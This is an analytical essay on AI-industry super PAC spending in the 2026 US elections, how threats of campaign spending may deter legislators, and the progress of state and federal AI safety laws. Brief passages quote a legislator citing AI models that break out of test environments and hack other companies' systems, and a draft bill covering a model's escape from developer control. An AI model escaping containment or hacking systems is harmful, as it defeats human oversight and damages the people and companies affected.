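Fairshake's spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White's total is nearly the same, but she separates races with a clear favourite from competitive ones, which makes the record much less impressive. In 2024, the network cited a similar figure, 91 percent, as proof of what voters wanted. Its ads that year seldom mentioned crypto, so the figure couldn't show what voters thought about crypto even if the ads had decided every race.

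Public First called the 2026 results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The defeats of Graham and Flint were bad for Leading the Future, but most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. If Graham's defeat was a vote for strict AI rules, then Singer's defeat in Florida and Marques's in Alabama should count as votes against them. It is more reasonable to treat none of these defeats as a vote on AI regulation.

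Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a less partisan judgment. Stan reports that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman may be right about the industry's reputation, but he could not know whether the money affected votes, because he could not know how the same candidates would have done without it. The networks' claims of success have the same problem.

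### How to find out what the money did

Comparing winners with losers can make advertising look more or less effective than it is. It looks more effective when groups give to likely winners, and less effective when they spend heavily on an ally in trouble, as crypto companies did for Husted. The other side also often responds when one side buys more ads. Adjusting for race ratings helps only a little, because forecasters may already have taken the expected spending into account.

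Studying more races wouldn't show whether the ads work unless a group chose at random which races to advertise in. Even then, wins would be a poor measure of the ads' effect. Suppose the ads raise a candidate's chance of winning from 90 to 95 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 435 races with the ads and 435 without, or twice as many races in total as there are House seats.

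Measuring votes within a race is far more practical. A network could pair similar precincts in a primary and randomly choose one of each pair to get its online ads or mail. Election officials publish results by precinct, so the experiment wouldn't have to rely on surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised experiment of this type in a general election, with digital ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times. They found a small effect on the Democratic vote share, which they estimated fairly precisely.

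Some precincts could also receive an ad about AI instead of one about immigration or Trump. The results would show whether leaving out the sponsor's issue gained votes, and how many. A super PAC can risk such an experiment more easily than a candidate can, because it is active in many races and can apply what it learns in a March race to one in August, even if it loses the first.

Outsiders can't randomise a network's ads, but they could compare places on either side of a border between television markets, as the study of ads from 2000 to 2018 did. Where a congressional district lies in two markets, a committee may buy much more time in one than in the other. If, across many primaries, the committee's candidates did better than expected on the side with more ads, even after allowing for each candidate's home area, that would be decent evidence that the ads worked. The method can't be used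 for the most expensive race, in Manhattan, because the whole borough is in one market.

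## How the threat of spending works on legislators

A political spending network can lose most of its competitive races and still change policy if legislators who keep their seats start to avoid its issue. Deterrent spending targets one politician to change how others behave. When it works, spending reports show little of its effect, because the network has no reason to attack a legislator who backs down.

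### The threat to fund an opponent

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) try to explain why companies give so little. Federal sugar policy was worth over $1 billion to American sugar producers in 1998, but the industry's political committees gave only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Ansolabehere and colleagues had taken such small sums as a sign that donors weren't really buying policy. Chamon and Kaplan argue that a legislator also considers the money a group could give to her opponent.

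Suppose a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate in a race and would give $10,000 to her opponent if she refused to support its policy. Agreeing leaves her $12,000 further ahead of her opponent than refusing would, so she will concede as much as she would for an ordinary gift of that size. The weaker candidate's rival receives $2,000 if he agrees and would receive $10,000 if he refused, so he will concede as much as he would for a gift of $8,000. The group has spent $2,000 on concessions that would otherwise have cost $20,000.

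How much the group spends depends on how close the race is. In a close race, it wants promises from both candidates and can threaten to support either one against the other. In the simplest version of the model, both give in and neither receives any money. In a lopsided race, only the favourite's promise is worth much, so the group gives to her and threatens to fund her opponent. It never gives to both candidates in the same race.

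Data on House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit these predictions. Chamon and Kaplan looked at committees that divided their money fairly evenly between the parties. Even in the closest races, only about 7 percent of these committees' money went to matching gifts to both sides, while standard models predict nearly all of it would. The committees also gave more to candidates who won easily than to those in close races, an average of about $182,000 compared with $133,000.

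Giving to likely winners and ignoring their opponents is only indirect evidence of threats, because a company that just wanted a friendly hearing from whoever held the seat would do the same. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. Their main example is the tobacco industry, whose committees split their contributions almost equally between the parties in 1990 but gave 79 percent to Republicans by the 1998 elections, after many Democrats had turned against the industry. The shift could have been punishment, or the industry may have preferred the friendlier party.

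At the time, a committee could give a candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle, which limited how much it could threaten to give an opponent. Eleven sugar committees had at least that much in reserve, so a House member who defied the industry risked $110,000 in gifts to an opponent. Across all 435 seats, the possible gifts total $48 million, 40 times what the industry's committees gave to House candidates. Chamon and Kaplan's model implies that the 2010 court rulings on independent spending increased interest groups' influence, although the largest groups might spend less because their threats would be enough.

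The $48 million figure also shows the weakness of such threats. The sugar committees could threaten every member of the House, but their $800,000 reserve would pay for only about seven attacks of $110,000 each.

### Honest politicians under pressure

Candidates in the iceberg model care only about winning. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) begins with a policymaker whose desire for re-election leads him to choose good policies in all circumstances. When "nasty" interest groups can harass him, he chooses good policies in only some circumstances. Honest and able leaders may therefore adopt bad policies or delay reforms. Replacing such a leader might not help, because the same groups could threaten his successor.

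The public can respond by making it more expensive to apply pressure and by making office more rewarding. The second remedy seems less suited to super PACs, because they threaten to remove a politician from office, and he has more to lose when the office is more rewarding. Dal Bó and Di Tella also argue that it may be rational for voters to ignore negative reports about a politician's personal life and to elect "strong" leaders. Bores's supporters asked for something similar when they urged Manhattan voters to consider who was paying for the attacks on him.

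A later model, *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), combines bribes with threats of punishment. The threats make public office less attractive, so fewer able people seek it. Someone who knows AI policy well might therefore decide not to run for Congress, which is even harder to observe than a legislator's change of mind.

### When a legislator gives in

A legislator gives in when the chance that a group will target him, multiplied by the harm an attack would do him, exceeds the value to him of voting against the group. That value includes acting on his own convictions and any support the vote would win him. The harm includes the added risk of losing his seat, the time he must spend raising money and the damage to his reputation.

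Suppose 200 legislators each want to sponsor an AI law, and a group that opposes it has enough money to attack five of them. Each legislator gains 1 from sponsoring the law and loses 10 if attacked. If the group chose its targets at random, each sponsor would face a 2.5 percent risk of attack. The expected loss would be only 0.25, so all 200 would go ahead.

If the group instead promises to attack whoever moves first, the first legislator to move faces an almost certain loss of 10 for a gain of 1. Nobody wants to go first, so the group spends nothing. The table shows what happens if several legislators move together and the group attacks five of them at random.

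| Legislators who move together | Risk for each | Expected cost | Worth it for a gain of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | No |
| 5 | 100% | 10 | No |
| 20 | 25% | 2.5 | No |
| 50 | 10% | 1 | Break-even |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5 | Yes |
| 200 | 2.5% | 0.25 | Yes |

More than 50 legislators could safely defy the group if each trusted the others to join in. The threat of spending should therefore deter legislators more from introducing bills than from voting for them, since everyone votes at the same time in a floor vote. Voting together doesn't protect them completely, because the group can still target legislators who voted yes and face difficult primaries.

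Advertising on other subjects makes the threat stronger. A legislator can't protect himself by taking a popular position on AI, because the ads can attack any weakness he has, as those about Bores's work at Palantir did. Few voters will reward him for sponsoring the law, since AI is a low priority for most of them. The ads don't have to be very effective, because even a small increase in the risk of losing his seat may matter more to him than a bill that most voters will never hear about.

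The group also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Attacking a legislator who has already sponsored the bill costs money and can't undo the sponsorship. A group that plans to be active for many years still has a reason to attack, because nobody would believe its next threat if it didn't. Large reserves help too. Leading the Future reported about $51 million on hand in April 2026, according to Axios. That would pay for six more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores, so it is fairly realistic to assume that a group can afford to punish five legislators.

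### Evidence that the networks meant to deter

When Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to stop Bores, it also warned other politicians, promising to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates" around the country who "play political games" with American leadership in AI. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, which the advocacy group Encode reposted, described the attack on Bores as payback for his AI safety bill.

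Bores wrote in The Nation (2026) that the network's founders had said publicly they wanted to "make an example" of him. He had an obvious interest in presenting the attacks that way. Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, gave a milder account in May, telling Axios that it supported policymakers who "believe in putting the politics and extremes aside". He was announcing endorsements of three Democrats who had all said AI needs regulation.

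The endorsements show that the network didn't oppose everyone who wanted AI rules, but they are consistent with deterrence. The network could reward legislators who were willing to leave AI rules to Congress and punish those who wrote strong state laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the network was warning it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. That is close to the first-mover strategy in the example.

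The network also planned for its nonprofits to publish legislative scorecards, beginning in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio, according to Future Caucus' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*. Many interest groups publish scorecards, which can simply inform supporters, but legislators can also learn from them which votes a group with a large reserve is watching.

Fairshake provided the model. A magazine article reposted by Coinlive described its attacks on Katie Porter as a way to show that technology leaders could be politically brutal in defending their interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* argues that a typical donation used to buy little more than a legislator's attention, and that AIPAC was the main exception until crypto escalated in 2024. That account probably overstates how new the tactic was. Chamon and Kaplan cite earlier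 research on groups that tried to punish incumbents, often in primaries, including the conservative Club for Growth and the progressive MoveOn.

It is less clear how many legislators changed position because of the threats. Claypool writes that the crypto industry used its money to "discipline sitting lawmakers", but he doesn't name one who changed position. The accounts of Fairshake's influence come mainly from critics and people close to the network, and legislators rarely have a reason to say publicly that they feared a donor.

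The best evidence that politicians fear tech spending is about candidates. Bores wrote in June that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. Politico reported in September that consultants in three House races had given similar advice because they feared tech money. This is fairly good evidence that the threat affected campaigns, because the consultants had little to gain by inventing a danger. It doesn't show that anyone voted differently in Congress.

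### Politicians who weren't deterred

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, is a counterexample. In early 2026 the White House pressed him to drop a bill requiring more transparency from AI companies. He kept defending AI safety rules and campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs". Axios reported that he won election to the state Senate in the June primaries and planned to keep working on AI there.

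Fiefia's win shows that a Republican could defy both the industry and his party's president on AI and still advance. It is weaker evidence of how much an attack would hurt a candidate, because the Axios account mentions no AI super PAC that spent against him. A legislator considering a similar bill would want to know whether Fiefia survived a large advertising campaign or never faced one.

State legislators in general kept proposing AI bills. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they had introduced more than in the previous year, including some by Republicans. After Bores's defeat, The New Republic reported that some people feared politicians would become even more reluctant to regulate AI. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on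 superintelligent AI.

These examples show that the threat didn't deter every legislator, but it may still have had some effect. Public concern about AI was rising and might have produced even more bills without the threat. Legislators can also respond to a threat by introducing weaker bills, which a simple count would miss.

An attack can also help its target raise money. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that politicians would be less likely to pass AI rules if the industry defeated him. It quoted his campaign's claim that the network wanted to make an example of him. The threat to other politicians gave people outside Manhattan a reason to support Bores. But this may work much better for the first target than for the fifth, who would be competing with four others for the same donors.

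After the primary, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the network was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race, but that politicians didn't seem to fear it much afterward. Brad Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for AI safety advocates. Kovacevich dismissed this as spin.

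The attack drew a well-funded response, which should make another less likely. But whoever writes the next AI law will also notice that the legislator who wrote this one lost. The consultants' advice in September suggests that some campaigns were still afraid three months later.

By October the network looked weaker. Hashim and Irwin reported that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. In Dal Bó and Di Tella's terms, the employees had made pressure harder to apply. The network's spending in safe seats included $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

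The move to safe seats could be deterrence rather than retreat. Under the iceberg model, an influential group gives mainly to likely winners and keeps a reserve to frighten everyone else, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million. Its support for Moran fits deterrence less well, because legislators have less reason to fear a group that helps someone who has sponsored an AI safety bill.

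### Insurance against an attack

Public First responded to the threat by promising to help legislators who were attacked. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to know they didn't need to fear "the Death Star" showing up if they engaged with AI policy. The promise works like insurance, in that it reduces the harm to the legislator but doesn't prevent the attack.

In the example with 200 legislators, the first sponsor would lose 10 and gain 1. Insurance would have to cover more than 90 percent of that loss to make going first worthwhile. Public First and other groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, so they may well have offset the damage from the ads. Other legislators can't be sure of that, because he still lost.

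Public First kept its promise to help when Leading the Future attacked Bores, but its money is limited and it might not be able to help several legislators at once. Politico puts Public First's share of the spending for Bores at roughly $12 million, about half of what its super PACs spent on all federal races by late October. If Leading the Future had attacked five legislators with $8 million each, just matching that spending would have cost $40 million.

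Public First's money can deter people too. A Republican who wants to sponsor a bill preempting state AI laws may fear that the network will support his opponent. In an NPR report that Michigan Public carried before the Manhattan primary, Molly White said that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported, according to Hashim and Irwin. Such spending could make politicians hesitate to accept the industry's help.

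Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one interest group, so it doesn't predict what happens when two rivals make threats. If the threats are equally strong, they might cancel out and leave a legislator free to follow his voters or his own judgment. He might also avoid taking a position on AI so that neither side has a reason to attack him. In a state legislature, such avoidance would help companies that want fewer rules, but in Congress it would help those who want to keep state laws, because preempting those laws requires passing a federal bill.

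### How to measure silence

A bill that nobody introduces leaves no public record. If a threat works perfectly, there are no bills and no attacks, but the same is true if legislators have no interest in the subject. A legislator who stays quiet about AI may be afraid, busy with other issues or waiting for Congress to act. Interviews help only a little, because legislators who changed their minds out of fear may give another explanation.

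Studies of campaign money can also miss the effect. Ferguson and colleagues compared House Democrats' crypto votes with the money spent to support or oppose each member. A member who voted yes to avoid an attack might appear in their data as having received nothing. If many members did this, the comparison would understate the industry's influence.

Withdrawn bills and lost sponsors would be more direct evidence. Congress records the date a cosponsor withdraws from a bill, so researchers could check whether withdrawals became more common after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. Several withdrawals soon after a threat, with no change in the bill's text, would be harder to explain another way than a single withdrawal, which could have many causes. Emails or early drafts could show whether a sponsor removed a provision because of the network.

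Researchers could also compare legislators seeking re-election with those retiring, who are less exposed to an attack because they have no re-election to lose. Suppose the share of members sponsoring strict AI bills fell from 20 to 12 percent among those seeking re-election, but only from 20 to 18 percent among those retiring. The extra drop of 6 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the threat's effect. Retiring members may differ in other ways, so it would be worth checking whether sponsorship of bills on unrelated subjects showed the same gap.

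States hold primaries on different dates, which allows a cleaner comparison. House members in safe seats face little electoral danger between their own primary and the next election cycle. In 2026, a Texan in such a seat who won the March primary outright reached that point months before a New Yorker with a primary in June. If fear of a primary kept members quiet, those whose primaries were over should have become more willing to sponsor AI bills than those still waiting. Even this test could miss some of the effect, because a network with money left over can spend it against a member two years later.

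## What happened to AI regulation

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted safety laws for companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Congress spent much of that time arguing over whether to preempt such laws. By early December 2026, it had neither preempted them nor passed its own safety law.

The AI networks' money did not change who voted in Congress during this period, because Chris Gober and the other newcomers who won in November do not take office until January 2027. Until then, the money could only influence people who already held office.

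| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Would have blocked most of them for up to ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Is a state law | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Uses lawsuits and funding against them | Still contested |
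| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Is a state law | Takes effect January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Would override those on AI development for three years | Not passed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would set uniform national standards | Not passed |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Is a state law | Takes effect January 2027 |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Would override them | Not passed |
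| November 2026 | Two House proposals | Would keep stronger ones | Not passed |

### A defeat before the networks existed

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies wanted the moratorium. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and Anthropic's chief executive opposed it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to take it out of the bill.

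Leading the Future registered its super PAC the next month and Public First started in November, so the vote is a useful baseline for how preemption fared without either network's money. It lost heavily, though opposition was weaker than the 99–1 count suggests. A compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had just collapsed, and Cruz voted to remove the provision once he was sure to lose. The defeat may also have helped bring about this funding by persuading some investors that they needed a political network.

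### Milder laws in California and New York

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted from liability toward transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom signed one of the new bills, the less strict SB 53, in September 2025. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups opposed it.

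The shift away from liability began about a year before the AI election networks existed, so their money can't explain it. Lobbying and Newsom's veto explain it much better. California still has to decide how to carry out SB 53, and companies can influence those decisions. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that these decisions will matter well beyond the state.

New York's legislature passed Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law still requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks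 and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Company lobbying and California's example were probably the main reasons the bill was weakened. Companies had lobbied against it for months, and California's SB 53 gave Hochul a model that large developers already had to follow. The timing of Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is suspicious, since the group announced it in November and ran its first ad in the month Hochul signed the law. But that ad was a small purchase and attacked Bores, not Hochul. Leading the Future came to support the weakened law, but it isn't clear that its campaign caused the changes.

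The pattern extends beyond these two states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. This is a substantial success for companies that want lighter rules, but their super PACs do not explain all of it, since SB 1047 failed without them.

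### Preemption by defense bill and executive order

Republican leaders in the House tried again in November 2025. According to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, they considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump publicly backed the idea the next day. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

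The leaders dropped preemption from the bill within weeks. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called preemption "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The same article cites a Forbes profile of a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws. One of the main groups defending those laws was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First.

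By then, Leading the Future had promised to spend heavily in the midterms, so members of Congress knew about the money. The promised spending and the president's support weren't enough to get preemption into a bill that was nearly certain to pass. The network might have made the attempt to add preemption more appealing to some Republicans, but divisions within the party mattered more.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws the department considered too burdensome, and it put some broadband funding at risk for states that had them. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since then and maintains that no president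 or agency can erase such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the framework that Leading the Future's nonprofit later promoted. The White House argued in it that states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children, and would still control where companies build data centers.

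White House pressure had its clearest success in Utah, where the administration stopped Doug Fiefia's bill on risk disclosures, according to Deseret News (2026). Chris Stewart, the other co-founder of Public First, said he was "disappointed". Fiefia still won his state Senate race.

None of this required a congressional ad. Election money may have helped indirectly, because Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had supported Trump's 2024 campaign before they funded Leading the Future. But Trump had his own reasons for wanting one national rule. He presented AI as a source of investment and a contest with China.

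### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterward, most noticeably among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Later that month his administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

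This is the best case for a safety event having caused a policy change. The White House had favored light rules for more than a year and changed its approach within about two months of the announcement. The networks' spending grew more gradually, and much of it came from donors who wanted lighter rules. Public First's money could have encouraged the change, but it is hard to see why it would have influenced White House officials, who weren't running for office.

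The change also reached Congress. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day, potentially much more than under New York's law.

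In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use them. Accounts disagree about whether the draft would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override Illinois's law, among others. But a document from Trahan's office said that all three laws would be "federalized", and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt them. The second reading seems right, because those laws regulate developers. State attorneys general would keep a role, enforcing the federal rules.

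Both networks had some reason to support such a bargain. Leading the Future wanted a national framework, and Carson had said that preemption would be natural as part of a comprehensive federal law. But he thought this draft didn't qualify, and he called overriding the states a "generational mistake". Bullock, who works at a legal institute focused on AI, called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance.

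Roll Call reported that ARI was already running ads in Trahan's home state to ask her not to support a ban on state AI laws. Carson's side was evidently willing to advertise about AI to change a particular legislator's mind, even though Public First mostly avoided the subject when it wanted a candidate to win.

Republicans held both chambers and the White House, so Democrats who wanted a federal safety law in 2026 had to offer something in return. This is a simpler explanation than fear of AI money for why Trahan and the other Democrats on the draft accepted preemption, though fear is also possible. Trahan had also faced strong criticism over preemption before the draft came out, and the latest ads against it came from the side that wanted stricter rules.

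On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors say in their summary that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

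### Illinois adds audits

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, and the governor signed it in July. Like the California and New York laws, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois was also the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

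The Illinois law is evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Leading the Future had spent money in the state's March congressional primaries and planned to score state legislators on their AI votes. The legislators still passed a stronger law than California's, but they did so two months after their own primaries, when most of them had little to fear from an ad campaign for nearly two years. A similar vote in the months before a primary would be a stronger test of deterrence.

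Public concern, the announcement of Mythos, and the laws in the other two states may all have helped. A company that already publishes a safety framework for California has less reason to fight a requirement to publish one for Illinois. The timing is not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

By September the Senate was discussing rules stricter in one respect than any state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would override state AI laws and require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

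Fourteen months earlier, Cruz had pushed for a moratorium on state AI laws with no comparable federal rules to replace them. Now he was negotiating over a power to block models. Election money is unlikely to have moved him in that direction, since most of it favored lighter rules. More likely reasons are the safety concerns that had changed the White House's approach and the need for Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

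The main dispute in the talks was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had also canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Those are ordinary reasons for a bill to stall, and they can explain the delay without any influence from super PACs.

In late September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Data centers' effect on power bills was one of the public's main complaints about AI. The measure is therefore a better sign of the public's influence than the safety bills, since a voter angry about a data center may have no opinion on catastrophic risk.

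Anthropic has to meet the same standard as the companies on the other side. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that posed a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

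In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although it sounds strict. He argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Bores also criticized the draft. Anthropic's restricted donations to Public First Action don't make the company responsible for every position the network takes, or the network responsible for every position Anthropic takes. But the draft suggests that Anthropic, the network's best-known donor, may want less regulation than the network's supporters expect. Even a voter who learned that Anthropic was connected to an ad wouldn't have known which of these bills the winner was likely to support.

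### After the Democratic victory

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, December 7, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main campaign issue. It still expects the election to affect AI policy, possibly through a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not to end the differences among state laws.

Two proposals came out on November 19. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would be "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. Trahan made the other proposal, which would also keep stronger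 state laws.

That was a considerable change for Trahan, whose June draft included a three-year preemption. She had several reasons to change. ARI had advertised against preemption in her state, and safety groups had attacked the draft. Her party had also just won the House, which gave her less reason to trade away state laws for Republican support. The election was probably the most important reason, because it changed what she could get, while most of the criticism had been there since June. Saying more would take evidence from her office.

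The election does less to explain the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors had probably started before the vote, since sixteen days is a short time to conceive and agree on a broad bipartisan outline. They gave safety incidents as a reason. Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Politicians choose their stated reasons with care, but these incidents were real and recent.

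### Celeste Maloy and the members AI money backed

Maloy is the clearest case of a member who received help from an AI network and then acted on AI. The help came from Public First, whose Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC, paid for the ad that quoted Trump's praise of her. The committee reported in a filing that it had spent $920,548 on her by June 8, including $41,548 for mailers (Defending Our Values PAC, 2026).

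The committee's ad relied on Trump more than Maloy did, though neither the committee's cause nor her campaign required it to. Maloy and her opponent, Phil Lyman, both supported him but said little about him and campaigned on local issues, according to Michigan Public's *As Republican Party looks to future without Trump in office* (2026).

At a debate on June 16, a week before the primary, Maloy said she had "worked hard" against White House proposals to stop states from regulating AI. Lyman warned against government control of the technology, according to another Deseret News (2026) article. Republican voters could compare the two candidates on AI by watching the debate, but not from the ad alone.

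Her action in November was consistent with what she had said in June. She said the SAFE AI outline "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Public First doesn't appear to have bought this position, since she had acted as a go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House earlier in the year, before the committee's ads ran. She had also been chief legal counsel to Stewart when he was in Congress. Stewart told the newspaper that the group had interviewed her about AI like any other candidate before endorsing her, which would mean it picked her partly for views she already held.

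The money could still have mattered by keeping Maloy in office, because the outline might have had no Republican sponsor if Lyman had won. Lyman came close to beating Maloy at the party's convention in April, and an obscure group called Keeping America Strong spent $300,000 against her just before the primary. Its website showed a fake, entirely AI-generated video of Maloy. But she was the incumbent and had recently raised ten times as much as Lyman, so she would probably have won without Public First.

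Lyman tried to make the network an issue, saying of Maloy and the committee that "you don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner". But Maloy was defending state regulation against her own president, so it is hard to say what she gave in return for the committee's support. The remark is more convincing as a general complaint about influence.

Leading the Future's support for the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran is odder, because he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. If the network was trying to buy his opposition to AI safety bills, it began only after he had backed one. It may have just wanted to be on good terms with a member who was going to win anyway. Both members had AI records before they received help, which fits the view that sponsors mostly find people they can work with. Two members are too few to settle the question, and the first votes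 by newcomers such as Gober will be more informative.

### What the industry has won so far

The companies and investors who want lighter rules have not won federal preemption of state AI laws, the outcome they wanted most. It failed in the budget bill and then in the defense bill, and no later draft has passed. Senators also now want more in exchange for it. In 2025 the Senate considered blocking state laws without setting comparable federal safety rules. By September 2026 the senators negotiating over preemption wanted to pair it with a power to stop a model's release.

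The industry has been more successful at getting modest rules. California and New York dropped the strictest parts of earlier bills, and Utah's disclosure bill failed. Federal law still doesn't require frontier developers to take the safety measures in these proposals. A company that wanted preemption only if it came with a very light national standard might prefer the current situation to several of the pending bills.

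Public First's side has kept the states' authority to regulate AI, but it can't take all the credit either. Republican governors defended state laws before the network existed, and those laws stay in place if Congress does nothing. Public anger over jobs and data centers probably made the industry harder to defend, although it doesn't explain the details of bills on audits and catastrophic risks. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft did include provisions on AI's effects on workers, which respond more directly to the concern about jobs.

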